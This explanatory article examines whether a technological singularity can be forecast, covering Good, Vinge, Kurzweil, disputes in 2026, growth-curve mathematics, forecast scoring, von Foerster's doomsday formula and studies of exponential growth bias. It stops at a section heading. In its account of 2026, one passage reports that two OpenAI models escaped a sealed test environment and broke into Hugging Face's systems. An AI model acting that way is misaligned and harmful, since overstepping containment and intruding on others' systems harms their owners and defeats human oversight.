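# Can a technological singularity be forecast? Expert consensus, trend extrapolation and the record of predictions

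## What a singularity forecast claims and how it can be wrong

A technological singularity is a hypothesised point beyond which people can no longer control or foresee technological change. Most writers on the subject expect artificial intelligence (AI) to cause it by taking over research, designing its own successors and shortening the time between advances. Forecasters have predicted dates for it since the 1960s, and in 2026 several heads of technology companies announced that it had begun. Whether a singularity will happen and whether anyone can forecast it are separate questions. A forecaster may correctly expect one but get the decade wrong, or may be surprised by fast progress without having made a mistake.

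### Where the idea comes from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 obituary of his friend John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and of modern computing. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam recalled a conversation about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, though later writers often quote it as von Neumann's own words. It doesn't include a date or a mechanism.

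The statistician Irving John Good proposed the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century. His argument includes no estimate of how much better each machine would be than the last or how long each would take to build.

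Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its name. His own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, dates his first printed use to an opinion piece in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, but the text that people quote is *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), which he wrote for a NASA symposium ten years later. In it, he expected technology to produce entities with greater than human intelligence, which could be computers, networks, people closely coupled to computers or biologically improved people. From then on, he wrote, "our models must be discarded". He relied largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann had been referring to ordinary progress, whereas he himself held that a singularity requires a superhuman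 mind.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described a future period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly and people merge with their machines. He expected AI to reach human level around 2029 and the merger to come around 2045. He explicitly said that growth rates would stay finite, unlike in a mathematical singularity, where a quantity becomes infinite. The change would look like a rupture only to people without enhanced brains.

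### Three claims under one name

By 2007, the word "singularity" had several meanings. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who expects an intelligence explosion, sorted them into three schools, and each school needs its own test.

Kurzweil's school holds that technology improves along smooth exponential curves, so a forecaster can calculate when a machine will reach a given level. Testing this means choosing a quantity in advance, such as the computing speed that a thousand dollars buys, extending its curve, and comparing later measurements with it. The claim gains support if the quantity stays near the curve for decades and the predicted ability appears when the curve reaches the stated level. It fails if the quantity falls permanently below the curve, or if it reaches the stated level and the ability does not appear. A stall in one technology would not refute the claim. Kurzweil (2001), in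 *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted integrated circuits as the fifth technology to sustain the growth of computing, and expected a sixth to take over when they reached their limit.

Good's claim is about a runaway process, and Yudkowsky gives a roughly numerical condition for one. The process runs away if each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, a first improvement leads to ten in all, counting itself, and the process dies out. If the average is 1.1, the process never dies out, and the fiftieth round alone contains about 117 improvements. Evidence for a runaway would be a pace of progress that keeps rising while the number of human researchers and the supply of computers stay roughly level. If machines did most of the research and the pace merely settled at a new, higher level, that would be evidence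 against it. Vinge also described a possible refutation, in which hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design.

The remaining claim is Vinge's, that prediction fails past a certain horizon because people cannot guess what a more intelligent mind will do. He was right if forecasters who did better than chance before the horizon do no better than chance after it. Nobody can run this test until the horizon has been passed, so for now the claim can only be judged by argument. Kurzweil rejects it, arguing that people can reason abstractly about minds greater than their own.

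Yudkowsky argues that the strong versions of the three schools' claims contradict one another, so they cannot all be right. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. This conflicts with the horizon claim, that the future beyond that arrival can't be predicted. It also conflicts with the runaway claim, because smarter designers working at machine speed should outpace the old trend.

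### The 2026 dispute over the word

During 2026 the argument moved from when the singularity would come to whether it was already here. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) recounts that Elon Musk said in January that it was. In May Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) points out that this is a different position from Musk's, though both use the same term. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Musk repeated his claim on 22 July, and three days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity."

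The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within days in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*. He complained that, as far as he knew, "none of them has actually defined what they mean", and then tried out the available definitions himself. He argued that technology has not escaped human control, because people can still switch it off, and that people have not merged with computers. He also argued that machines do not outdo the best human experts at everything, because current systems could manage at most two of the ten feats on which he had made a bet. The break-in did not impress other sceptics either. Brian Jackson, an analyst interviewed in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), noted that the models were pursuing a task that people had given them and that OpenAI was able to shut them down.

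Two later announcements did come with something like a definition. In August the founders of the payments company Stripe (2026) wrote to investors that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity". Their reason, quoted in the scornful commentary *The silicon god delusion*, was "a large inflection in long-run trends", such as the rate at which people start companies. Kahn reports that incorporations through Stripe's own service more than doubled and new sign-ups rose 50% in a year. Anyone can check such a claim, but it is modest. An analysis of US census data that Kahn cites finds 20% more one-person firms since 2025 and roughly no growth in larger ones, and a boom in one-person firms could happen without superhuman intelligence.

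Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, went further in an October lecture to the International Monetary Fund. He took the singularity to mean that AI speeds up science and technology as a whole until people struggle to keep up, and he quoted Vinge in support (Clark, 2026, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun*). Mathematics in late 2026 fits this description well, though it is only one field and Clark's definition covers all of science. Earlier in October, after Marcus wrote, OpenAI had released 722 AI-generated papers on more than 370 open problems. Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or even years to work through them.

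Whether the singularity has begun depends on the definition. There is a fair case that it has in Stripe's sense. In Clark's sense, the case is strong for one science and open for the rest. The merger Kurzweil describes has plainly not begun. Good's runaway is the hardest to judge. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published a year before his podcast remark, Altman called the use of AI in AI research "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that rewrites its own code unaided. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also saw only "first stirrings", according to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, because current systems do not keep learning from experience.

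### Event, date, speed and consequences

A forecast can thus be wrong about the event itself as well as its date. Kurzweil recounts that at a 2003 conference James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, predicted that in fifty years drugs would let people eat as much as they want without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that such drugs would be available in five to ten years. The obesity drugs that spread in the 2020s work mainly by reducing appetite. If they count as the predicted drugs, Kurzweil's date was too early and Watson's too late. On a stricter reading, the predicted drugs have not arrived, so Kurzweil was wrong and Watson's forecast remains open until 2053.

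How fast the change will happen is a separate claim from when it will happen. Vinge expected it to come faster than any earlier technical revolution, and asked what the world would look like "a month or two (or a day or two)" afterwards. Altman's essay describes wonders becoming routine, one after another. The two could agree on the year machines overtake people and still disagree about whether the following year will feel normal.

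A forecast can be wrong about the consequences even if it is right about everything else. Vinge thought the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived, while Altman expects the result to be "hugely positive". On a smaller scale, Marcus points to employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI and then quietly hired people again. A forecaster could have correctly predicted what the software would do but still misjudged its effect on employment.

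### Linear growth, exponential growth and the logarithmic scale

Forecasts often get the speed of change wrong because they assume the wrong growth curve. Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor. In the table, both quantities start at 1, and each year the linear one gains 1 while the exponential one doubles.

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logarithm (base 10) of the exponential |
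|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 1.51 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 3.01 |
| 20 | 21 | 1,048,576 | 6.02 |

After one year nobody could tell the two quantities apart. Suppose a forecaster in year 10 sees that the exponential quantity grew by 512 over the past year and assumes it will grow by the same amount every year. The forecast for year 20 is 6,144, but the true figure is about 170 times larger. Kurzweil calls this habit the "intuitive linear" view and blames it for most underestimates of technology. He illustrates it with a lake where lily pads double every few days. The owner feels safe enough to go on holiday when the pads cover a little under 1% of the water, and seven doublings later they cover all of it.

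Kurzweil uses the same reasoning to convert other people's dates into his own. When a Nobel laureate said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years off, Kurzweil accepted that they would take a hundred years of work at the current rate of progress, but replied that this work would take only 25 years because the rate doubles every decade. That figure is correct if each decade is counted at the speed reached by its end, since ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to a hundred years of work. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the work takes about 30 years. This choice in the arithmetic moves the date by five years, but the assumption that progress doubles every decade affects it far more.

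A logarithmic scale makes exponential growth easier to see. It gives equal space to equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. Kurzweil's example is the early internet, which grew from 20,000 to 80,000 connected machines in two years during the 1980s and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. On an ordinary chart, the earlier rise is too small to see. On a logarithmic chart, both rises have the same height and slope because each is a fourfold increase. The last column of the table gains about 0.30 every year, so it plots as a straight line. When Kurzweil plotted 49 calculating machines of the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, the points curved upwards, which means that the growth rate was itself rising.

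Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, so it has no "knee of the curve", the moment at which Kurzweil says growth turns explosive. The bend that people see on an ordinary chart depends on the range of the axes. A line that has been straight so far may still level off or steepen later, since several kinds of growth look much alike in their early stages.

### Medians, calibration and the Brier score

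A serious forecast of when an event will happen assigns probabilities to a range of dates. Someone might give the event a 10% chance of happening by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The median forecast is 2040, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Newspapers tend to report this as a prediction that the event will happen in 2040, although the forecaster would not be much surprised if it happened in 2033 or 2060.

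A group of forecasts also has a median, which is the middle answer. If five experts name 2030, 2035, 2045, 2070 and 2200, the median is 2045, but the average is 2076 because the one distant date raises it. Unlike an average, a median can still be calculated if an expert answers "never".

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred events and about ten happen, the forecaster is well calibrated at that probability. If thirty happen, the 10% estimates were too low.

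Good calibration does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says "30%" every morning has perfect calibration and nothing to tell anyone. The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, captures the difference. For each question, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result; then average over all the questions. Zero is perfect, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25. The person who says "30%" every morning averages 0.21. A better forecaster in the same town, who says 90% on a quarter of the days and 10% on the rest and is well calibrated at both levels, averages 0.09. (Some studies use Brier's original formula, which doubles all these figures.)

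### Surprise and systematic error

Events that forecasters give a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. When one does happen, people are right to be surprised, but the forecast may still have been sound. If ten unrelated events each have a 10% chance, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them happens. A field that makes hundreds of forecasts will therefore produce surprising misses every year, even if every forecaster is flawless.

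One failed forecast is not enough to show that the forecaster's method was bad, because someone who is 90% sure of each of ten things should expect to be wrong about one of them. Ulam wrote in his memoir that von Neumann guessed the political events that led to the Second World War, and the course of the war itself, with amazing accuracy. After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to follow almost at once, and none did. Ulam suspected that von Neumann's approach, borrowed from game theory, was too formal. He may have been right, but the miss could also have been bad luck.

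Systematic error means missing in the same direction on many independent questions. Suppose that forecasters name a median date for each of twenty events. If the medians are sound, each event is as likely to come early as late, and sixteen or more will come early by chance only about six times in a thousand. Sixteen early arrivals would therefore be strong evidence that the forecasters underestimate the pace of change. With four events, three or more will come early by chance almost a third of the time, so three early arrivals would be very weak evidence.

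Forecasting errors should be counted separately only if they are independent. If one cause, such as a burst of spending on computer chips, brings twenty AI milestones forward together, forecasters have made one error rather than twenty. Memory also distorts the count, since people talk about the machine that arrived ten years early and forget overdue ones such as the flying car.

Judging long-dated forecasts only by the events that have already happened is misleading. In 2026, an event with a median forecast date of 2040 may already have happened early, but it cannot yet have happened late, so every settled case will be early however good the forecasters were. A fair test compares the number of events that have happened with the probabilities the forecasters gave for the present date. If they gave each of forty events a 10% chance of happening by 2026, about four should have happened by now,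 so four early arrivals would be no sign of error. Fifteen would be hard to explain by luck unless the events shared a cause.

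## The mathematics of growth curves and what early data can reveal

An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere along its length. If a quantity grows as x(t) = x₀·e^(gt), it multiplies by e^(gs) over any period of s years, whenever that period starts. Rescaling the vertical axis therefore makes the stretch from 1980 to 2000 match the stretch from 2000 to 2020 exactly. Because of this property, called scale invariance, Kurzweil's "knee" cannot mark a date.

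If a quantity doubles every two years and is plotted so that its latest value touches the top of the page, the curve was at a tenth of that height 3.3 doublings earlier, or about six and a half years, so growth seems to have taken off within the past decade. The take-off appears in the mid-1980s on a chart drawn in 1990 and in the mid-2010s on one drawn in 2020, so its apparent date depends on when the chart is drawn. Theodore Modis, a physicist who has spent decades fitting growth curves to historical data, raises the same objection in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012).

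To get a date from an exponential curve, a forecaster has to choose a threshold independently of the curve, such as an estimate of the computing power of a human brain, and calculate when the curve will cross it. Errors in the threshold change the date fairly little. If computing power doubles every two years, an estimate that is ten times too low moves the predicted date less than seven years earlier. The larger risk is that the growth isn't exponential.

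### Hyperbolic growth and its built-in date

Hyperbolic growth does contain a date. Its simplest equation is

dx/dt = a·x^(1+ε)

where x is the size of the quantity, a sets the pace and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly growth feeds on size. Dividing both sides by x gives the percentage growth rate, a·x^ε. If ε is zero, the rate is constant and the growth is exponential. If ε is positive, the rate rises as x rises. Moving the x terms to one side and integrating from a starting value x₀ gives

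x(t) = (x₀^(−ε) − ε·a·t)^(−1/ε)

The bracket starts out positive and shrinks by the same amount every year. When it reaches zero, x is infinite, and this happens at

T = 1/(ε·a·x₀^ε)

Mathematicians call this finite-time blow-up. With x₀ = 1, a = 0.03 and ε = 1, the first doubling takes 16.7 years, the next 8.3 and the next 4.2. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 33.3 years, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on add up to one.

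The table keeps the same starting value and the same a, and varies only ε.

| Year | ε = 0 (exponential) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 1.86 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 2.46 | 2.57 | 10 |
| 33 | 2.69 | 2.84 | 100 |
| 100 | 20 | 35 | – |
| 300 | 8,103 | 10 billion | – |
| Blow-up | never | year 333 | year 33 |

The curve with ε = 0.1 becomes infinite in year 333, but after ten years it is only half a percent above the 3% exponential, which always stays finite. Statisticians seldom know the size of a population or an economy that precisely. Even the curve that becomes infinite in year 33 is only 6% above the exponential after ten years, and an exponential growing at 3.6% would reach the same value.

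A quantity's growth rate is a better guide than its size. On a hyperbola, the growth rate equals 1/(ε × years left until blow-up). If ε = 1, the quantity must grow at 10% a year when ten years remain and at 20% when five remain. A predicted blow-up date therefore implies a growth rate for every year before it, and others can check those rates long before the date arrives.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so T is the date by which the equation must have failed. Growth may level off long before then, or collapse, or give way to a process that the old equation does not describe. Nothing in the equation indicates which. (Models of self-accelerating AI research use the same mathematics, with research progress in place of x.)

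### S-curves and hidden ceilings

Many growing quantities have a limit. The standard equation for this is the logistic, dx/dt = r·x·(1 − x/K), where x is the quantity and K is its ceiling. While x is small compared with K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential at rate r. Growth is fastest when x reaches half the ceiling, and then it slows. In the next table, the starting value is 1 and r is 0.3.

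| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.33 | 4.47 | 4.48 |
| 10 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| 15 | 47.6 | 82.7 | 90.0 |
| 20 | 80.3 | 288 | 403 |
| 30 | 98.8 | 890 | 8,103 |

At year five, a tenfold difference in the ceiling changes the value by only 3%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. By year 20, the three curves are easy to tell apart. Modis calculates when an S-curve becomes visibly different from the exponential it resembled at the start. When the quantity reaches 10% of its ceiling, the exponential is 11% too high. At 13% of the ceiling it is 15% too high, a gap he thinks most people would notice. The quantity must still grow more than sevenfold from there to reach its ceiling. His example from industry is cumulative US oil production since 1859. The 92 years of data up to 1951 don't settle which curve production was following, because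 an exponential fits them about as well as an S-curve does.

Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, measured how far a fitted ceiling can be from the true one. They ran some 35,000 fits on simulated data, varying the size of the errors and the share of the curve that the data covered. Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least half of the S-curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of its true value with 90% confidence. Modis later gave the confidence as 95%. This is reassuring only for late forecasts, because a curve that has covered half its range has already stopped accelerating, and at about that time anyone can see that growth is slowing.

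Every fitting program also tends to put the ceiling too low, according to *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007), because the fitted curve flattens as early as the data allow. Noisy data make this worse. Modis corrects for it by running several fits with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. His AIDS forecast was more accurate. At a time when some people feared for the survival of the species, his fit to data up to 1988 put the disease's ceiling at 2.3% of American deaths, and the figures for the following years levelled off near there.

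Modis's own work on world population shows how much a predicted ceiling depends on the choice of data. When he fitted an S-curve to estimates from the time of Christ to 2000, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75% either way. When he fitted the annual figures since 1950, he got about 9 billion, far outside the first estimate's error range. He suggests that further S-curves might follow the present one, eventually reaching the larger number. He also writes that the first curve is 23% complete, which can't be right, since the 2000 population of about 6 billion is less than half a percent of 1.75 trillion.

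### The singularity as a misread S-curve

Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the first half of an S-curve for endless acceleration. Modis accepts that a new technology can take over when an old one levels off, as Kurzweil expects in computing, but argues that the series of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off.

Modis's main evidence is a list of turning points in history, which Kurzweil also used for a central chart in his book. Modis collected 302 events from about fifteen timelines by different people and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the big bang to the internet. The milestones get closer together towards the present. He defined a milestone's importance as the amount of change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and he assumed that all the milestones are equally important. A shorter interval therefore implies a larger change.

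He then fitted two curves to the amounts of change. On the exponential curve, each milestone brings about 2.1 times as much change as the one before, so each interval is less than half as long. Like the ever shorter doublings of a hyperbola, these shrinking intervals lead to a blow-up. The next milestones should have come in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with infinite change soon after 2022. On the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of an S-curve, the pace of change peaked in the 1990s and the next milestones are due in 2033, 2078 and 2146. The bell-shaped curve fits the past only slightly better, which Modis calls a weak argument, and he relies on the forecasts to decide between the two curves.

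The exponential forecast has clearly failed. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, an update some twenty years after his original article, Modis reported no milestones at the predicted dates and still expected the next one around 2033. The bell-shaped forecast has not done well either. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) counts AI, big data and social media as a single milestone and dates it to 2023, ten years earlier than he had forecast. He now uses a shorter list of 14 milestones, beginning with the domestication of fire, and expects the next cluster around 2050.

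The new list does not show a slowdown yet. The intervals from modern physics to nuclear energy and from nuclear energy to the internet are both 46 years, and the interval from the internet to AI is 28, the shortest of all. The decline that Modis predicts appears only in the extrapolated part of his curve, and his own warning about fits that flatten too early applies to it. Modis also noted in 2012 that people remember recent events better than remote ones, so milestones would seem to crowd towards the present even if history were not accelerating. If this bias explains the pattern in the new list, the data support neither his S-curve nor Kurzweil's singularity.

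Korotayev, who studies long-run patterns in history, fitted a hyperbola to milestones of this kind and still reached a conclusion close to Modis's. He interprets the date when the formula becomes infinite as an inflection point, after which the pace of change will slowly decline.

### The forecast for Friday 13 November 2026

The best-known hyperbolic forecast concerns population. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* that gave a date for an infinite number of people. They began from the observation that animals in a confined space compete, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. People communicate and cooperate, the three argued, so a larger population can master its surroundings better and grow faster. They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, ranging from the time of Christ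 to the 1950s, and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t the year. The exponent is 1/ε, so ε is almost exactly 1. The formula typically missed the estimates by about 7%. The blow-up date had a margin of 5.5 years either way, but 2026.87 falls in the middle of November, and the authors named Friday the 13th. According to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026), it was also von Foerster's birthday.

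Von Foerster and his co-authors were not entirely serious. They wrote that their descendants would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention. Their paper ended with a call for birth control to hold the population at a chosen level.

The formula did well for three decades. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) notes that in the 1970s and 1980s it was more accurate than many demographers' projections. In 1987 the systems theorist Stuart Umpleby published an update titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, finds that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, halfway to the doomsday date. The historian Alan MacEachern,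 whom IBTimes UK cites, thinks the population fell behind around 1993. These two accounts nearly agree, because the formula gives 5.6 billion for the start of 1994, which is about the true figure.

The growth rate had departed from the formula much earlier. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) puts its peak at 2.1% a year in 1968 and finds that it has since halved, though other figures put the peak at 2.3% in 1963. The formula requires a rate of 0.99 divided by the years remaining, which was 1.7% in 1968, 2.1% in 1980 and 3% by 1993. In the 1960s the population was growing faster than this, so it rose above the predicted level. Actual growth fell below the required rate around 1980, but the population took more than a decade to fall back to the prediction. Someone who compared only the totals would therefore have trusted the formula until the 1990s, even though growth rates could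 have shown by the 1970s that the rate was falling when it should have been rising.

After that the gap widened quickly. The formula gives 6.9 billion people for 2000, 10.9 billion for 2010 and 26.6 billion for 2020. The actual population was about 8.3 billion in the months before the predicted date, according to TVOvermind's *Physicist Predicted In 1960 That Humanity Would Overwhelm Earth By 2026*.

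Growth left the curve because families in most of the world chose to have fewer children as they became richer in the twentieth century. For most of history, better technology had mainly fed more people, who came up with more ideas, but smaller families weakened the link between technology and population. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) calls that year the year the singularity was cancelled, and suggests that AI might revive it by turning money into researchers without more people. The margin of 5.5 years measured how closely the data fixed the date if the formula was right, and did not include the chance that the formula would stop being right. Even if the formula held, the data fixed the date less firmly than the margin implied. The physics blog post *End of the world in 2026?* points out that a blow-up around 2100 with an exponent of 1.17 also fits reasonably well.

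### Long-run studies of population and output

Later researchers extended the same idea further back in time and applied it to the economy. The economist Michael Kremer published an influential version in 1993. He assumed that for most of history income per person stayed near subsistence, so extra output supported more people, and that more people produced more new technology. He then tested whether population growth over a million years rose with population size. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) reports that Kremer found a strong effect, with ε at 1.22 for data up to 1960.

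In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson modelled two million years of estimated world product as a series of separate exponentials, rather than the single accelerating curve others had seen. In his preferred model, the economy doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and is moving towards a doubling every 6.3 years under industry. The model has a separate parameter for how abrupt each transition is. In the fitted model, the switch to farming is abrupt, which Hanson explains by competition between hunters and farmers for the same land, while the switch to industry is gradual and still incomplete.

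Hanson's model, which uses separate exponentials, misses the data by an average of 1.7%, while the best hyperbola misses by 10% and becomes infinite in 2004. The comparison favours separate exponentials, but less strongly than the gap suggests, because his model has about eight adjustable numbers to the hyperbola's three, and more adjustable numbers nearly always give a closer fit.

Hanson also asked what a further transition would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. The new economy would double every one to two weeks in this version of the paper, and every few days in the version from that December, Hanson (2000). The timing is much less certain. One of his models gives 1963, 2032 or 2066, depending on which earlier mode the industrial one is assumed to resemble. His preferred model gives 1976 or 1996, both already past when he wrote. Two or three past transitions are a very small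 sample, and Hanson describes the result as only weakly suggestive.

David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, added random shocks to the single accelerating curve. These shocks, such as plagues and lucky inventions, push output up or down and affect all later growth. He fitted the model to estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The best-fitting value of ε was 0.55, and the median year for output to become infinite was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Within the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about one in 10⁶⁹.

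The simulations also show that chance can shift the date of the explosion by thousands of years. Roodman ran twenty alternative histories from the same starting point in 10,000 BCE. In one, the economy explodes before 3000 BCE, and in others it has not exploded by 5000 CE. The range around 2047 is narrow because the forecast starts from the known size of the economy in 2019 and assumes that the equation will continue to hold.

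Roodman tested that assumption by fitting the model to the data before each date and checking how well it predicted output at that date. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulations, while the last four figures, all since 1990, were low by comparison. He concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model implies. A sudden break followed by steady growth is closer to Hanson's picture than to a smooth hyperbola. A plain hyperbola with ε at 0.55 and a blow-up in 2047 requires growth of nearly 7% in 2020, but Roodman finds that output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is less than 4% a year.

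He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run and could surge, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse. He doesn't expect infinite output. When he added natural resources to a related model and let growth use them up, output crashed instead of exploding.

### What the early data can support

The most serious objection to all these studies is that nobody measured the ancient economy. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BCE is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of 400 dollars a year. Before about 1800, his output series is largely his population series converted to dollars, so it adds little independent evidence. Many of the population figures come from the historians McEvedy and Jones, who wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Hanson found that the standard figures for the time before 10,000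 BCE were forty-year-old speculation from a single source. He replaced them with estimates from genetics, but the geneticists said their evidence could not rule out plain exponential growth over that whole period.

Small errors in such figures have large effects on growth rates. Suppose the population grew from 4 million to 5 million over 5,000 years. If the true starting number was 2 million, growth was about four times as fast. Whether growth accelerated afterwards depends partly on which number is right. The earliest two estimates in Roodman's series are also 5,000 years apart, so they give one average rate for the whole period. They cannot show whether growth rose smoothly, as in Roodman's curve, or jumped when people took up farming, as in Hanson's. Much of the evidence that could decide between the two curves is missing.

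Economists also disagree about the shape of growth in recent times, for which they have better data. In *Additive Growth*, the economist Thomas Philippon (2022) finds that productivity, the output from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. For earlier centuries, he finds that the yearly increase was constant within each period but larger in some periods than in others. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared the two patterns across countries and periods. Their method favoured constant increases even when they began by treating that pattern as unlikely. These findings do not directly contradict Roodman, since total output can accelerate when population and capital grow along with productivity.

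One way to avoid choosing among the curves is the "ignorance perspective" described in Coefficient Giving's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* People who take this view put little trust in any specific model of why growth sped up over the long run or why it has been roughly steady since 1900. They still give another large acceleration some probability because growth has sped up greatly over history, but that history doesn't show when it would happen.

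## Laboratory experiments on how people extend a rising curve

A forecaster who knows which curve a technology is following must still work out where it leads. Kurzweil's criticism of the "intuitive linear" view implies that people get this step wrong, a claim psychologists have tested since the 1970s. They call the error exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate compounding quantities, often by treating their growth as closer to linear than it is.

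### The pollution index

Wagenaar and Sagaria's *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975) is probably the first published experiment. They showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for an intuitive guess at its value five years later. The index grew roughly 2.7-fold each year, and at that rate it would reach 22,026 after five more years. About 90% of the participants guessed less than half of this, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth.

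The two psychologists described the guesses with a formula, which later researchers write as

b(t) = α·κ·(1+ρ)^(βt)

where κ is the latest value, ρ the true growth rate per year, t the number of years ahead and b(t) the value that a person expects. The number β (beta) measures how much of the compounding the person takes into account, and α (alpha) is a multiplier that makes up for some of what β leaves out. If both equal 1, the person is right. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, put β at about 0.20 for most people who saw numbers and at only 0.04 for those who saw graphs.

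In the pollution example, κ is 148, 1+ρ is about 2.72 and t is 5. With β at 0.2 and α at 1, the exponent shrinks from 5 to 1 and the guess is 148 × 2.72, or about 402. An α of 2.5 raises it to about 1,000, still less than 5% of the correct value. (Timmers and Wagenaar apply α afresh every year, so their equivalent figure is 1.2, which compounds to 2.5 over five years.)

If α is 1, a person with a β of 0.2 expects five years to bring only one year's growth, and so expects the index to reach 22,026 after 25 years instead of five. Errors in the yearly growth factor compound, so they are smaller than the resulting errors in the final value. Someone whose yearly factor is 13% too low predicts half the correct value after five years, and someone whose factor is 37% too low predicts a tenth.

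A longer record did not improve people's extrapolations, according to the follow-up paper *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*.

### Whether 22,026 is the right answer

The psychologist G. V. Jones objected that no continuation of a series is correct unless the experimenter says what rule the series follows. Many rules fit the same five numbers. For example, a fourth-degree polynomial passes exactly through all five values of the pollution index and gives 4,353 for the target year. A participant who somehow followed that curve would count among the 90% who guessed less than half the "correct" value. A parabola through the last three values gives 1,483, less than a tenth of the "correct" value, although it fits the earlier years badly, giving 43 instead of 7 for the second year.

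Jones thought that people do something like fitting simple polynomials to the differences between numbers. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, replied that people recognise the growth as exponential but misjudge its parameters. He thought it was well documented that people underestimate the growth, and that only the mental process behind this was unclear.

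There are two smaller weaknesses. The index values are rounded, so the ratios between them are uneven (2.33, 2.86, 2.75 and 2.69). This can't explain much, since a participant who kept multiplying by the latest ratio would have reached about 20,900. The pollution scenario matters more, because real pollution could not rise 2.7-fold a year for long, and a participant may sensibly have expected growth to slow, as it does in an S-curve.

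Jones's objection and the appeal to common sense are much weaker when the experimenter states the growth rate and asks for the result, because the question then has one right answer. A participant who allows for a slowdown is answering a different question from the one asked.

### An epidemic with a stated growth rate

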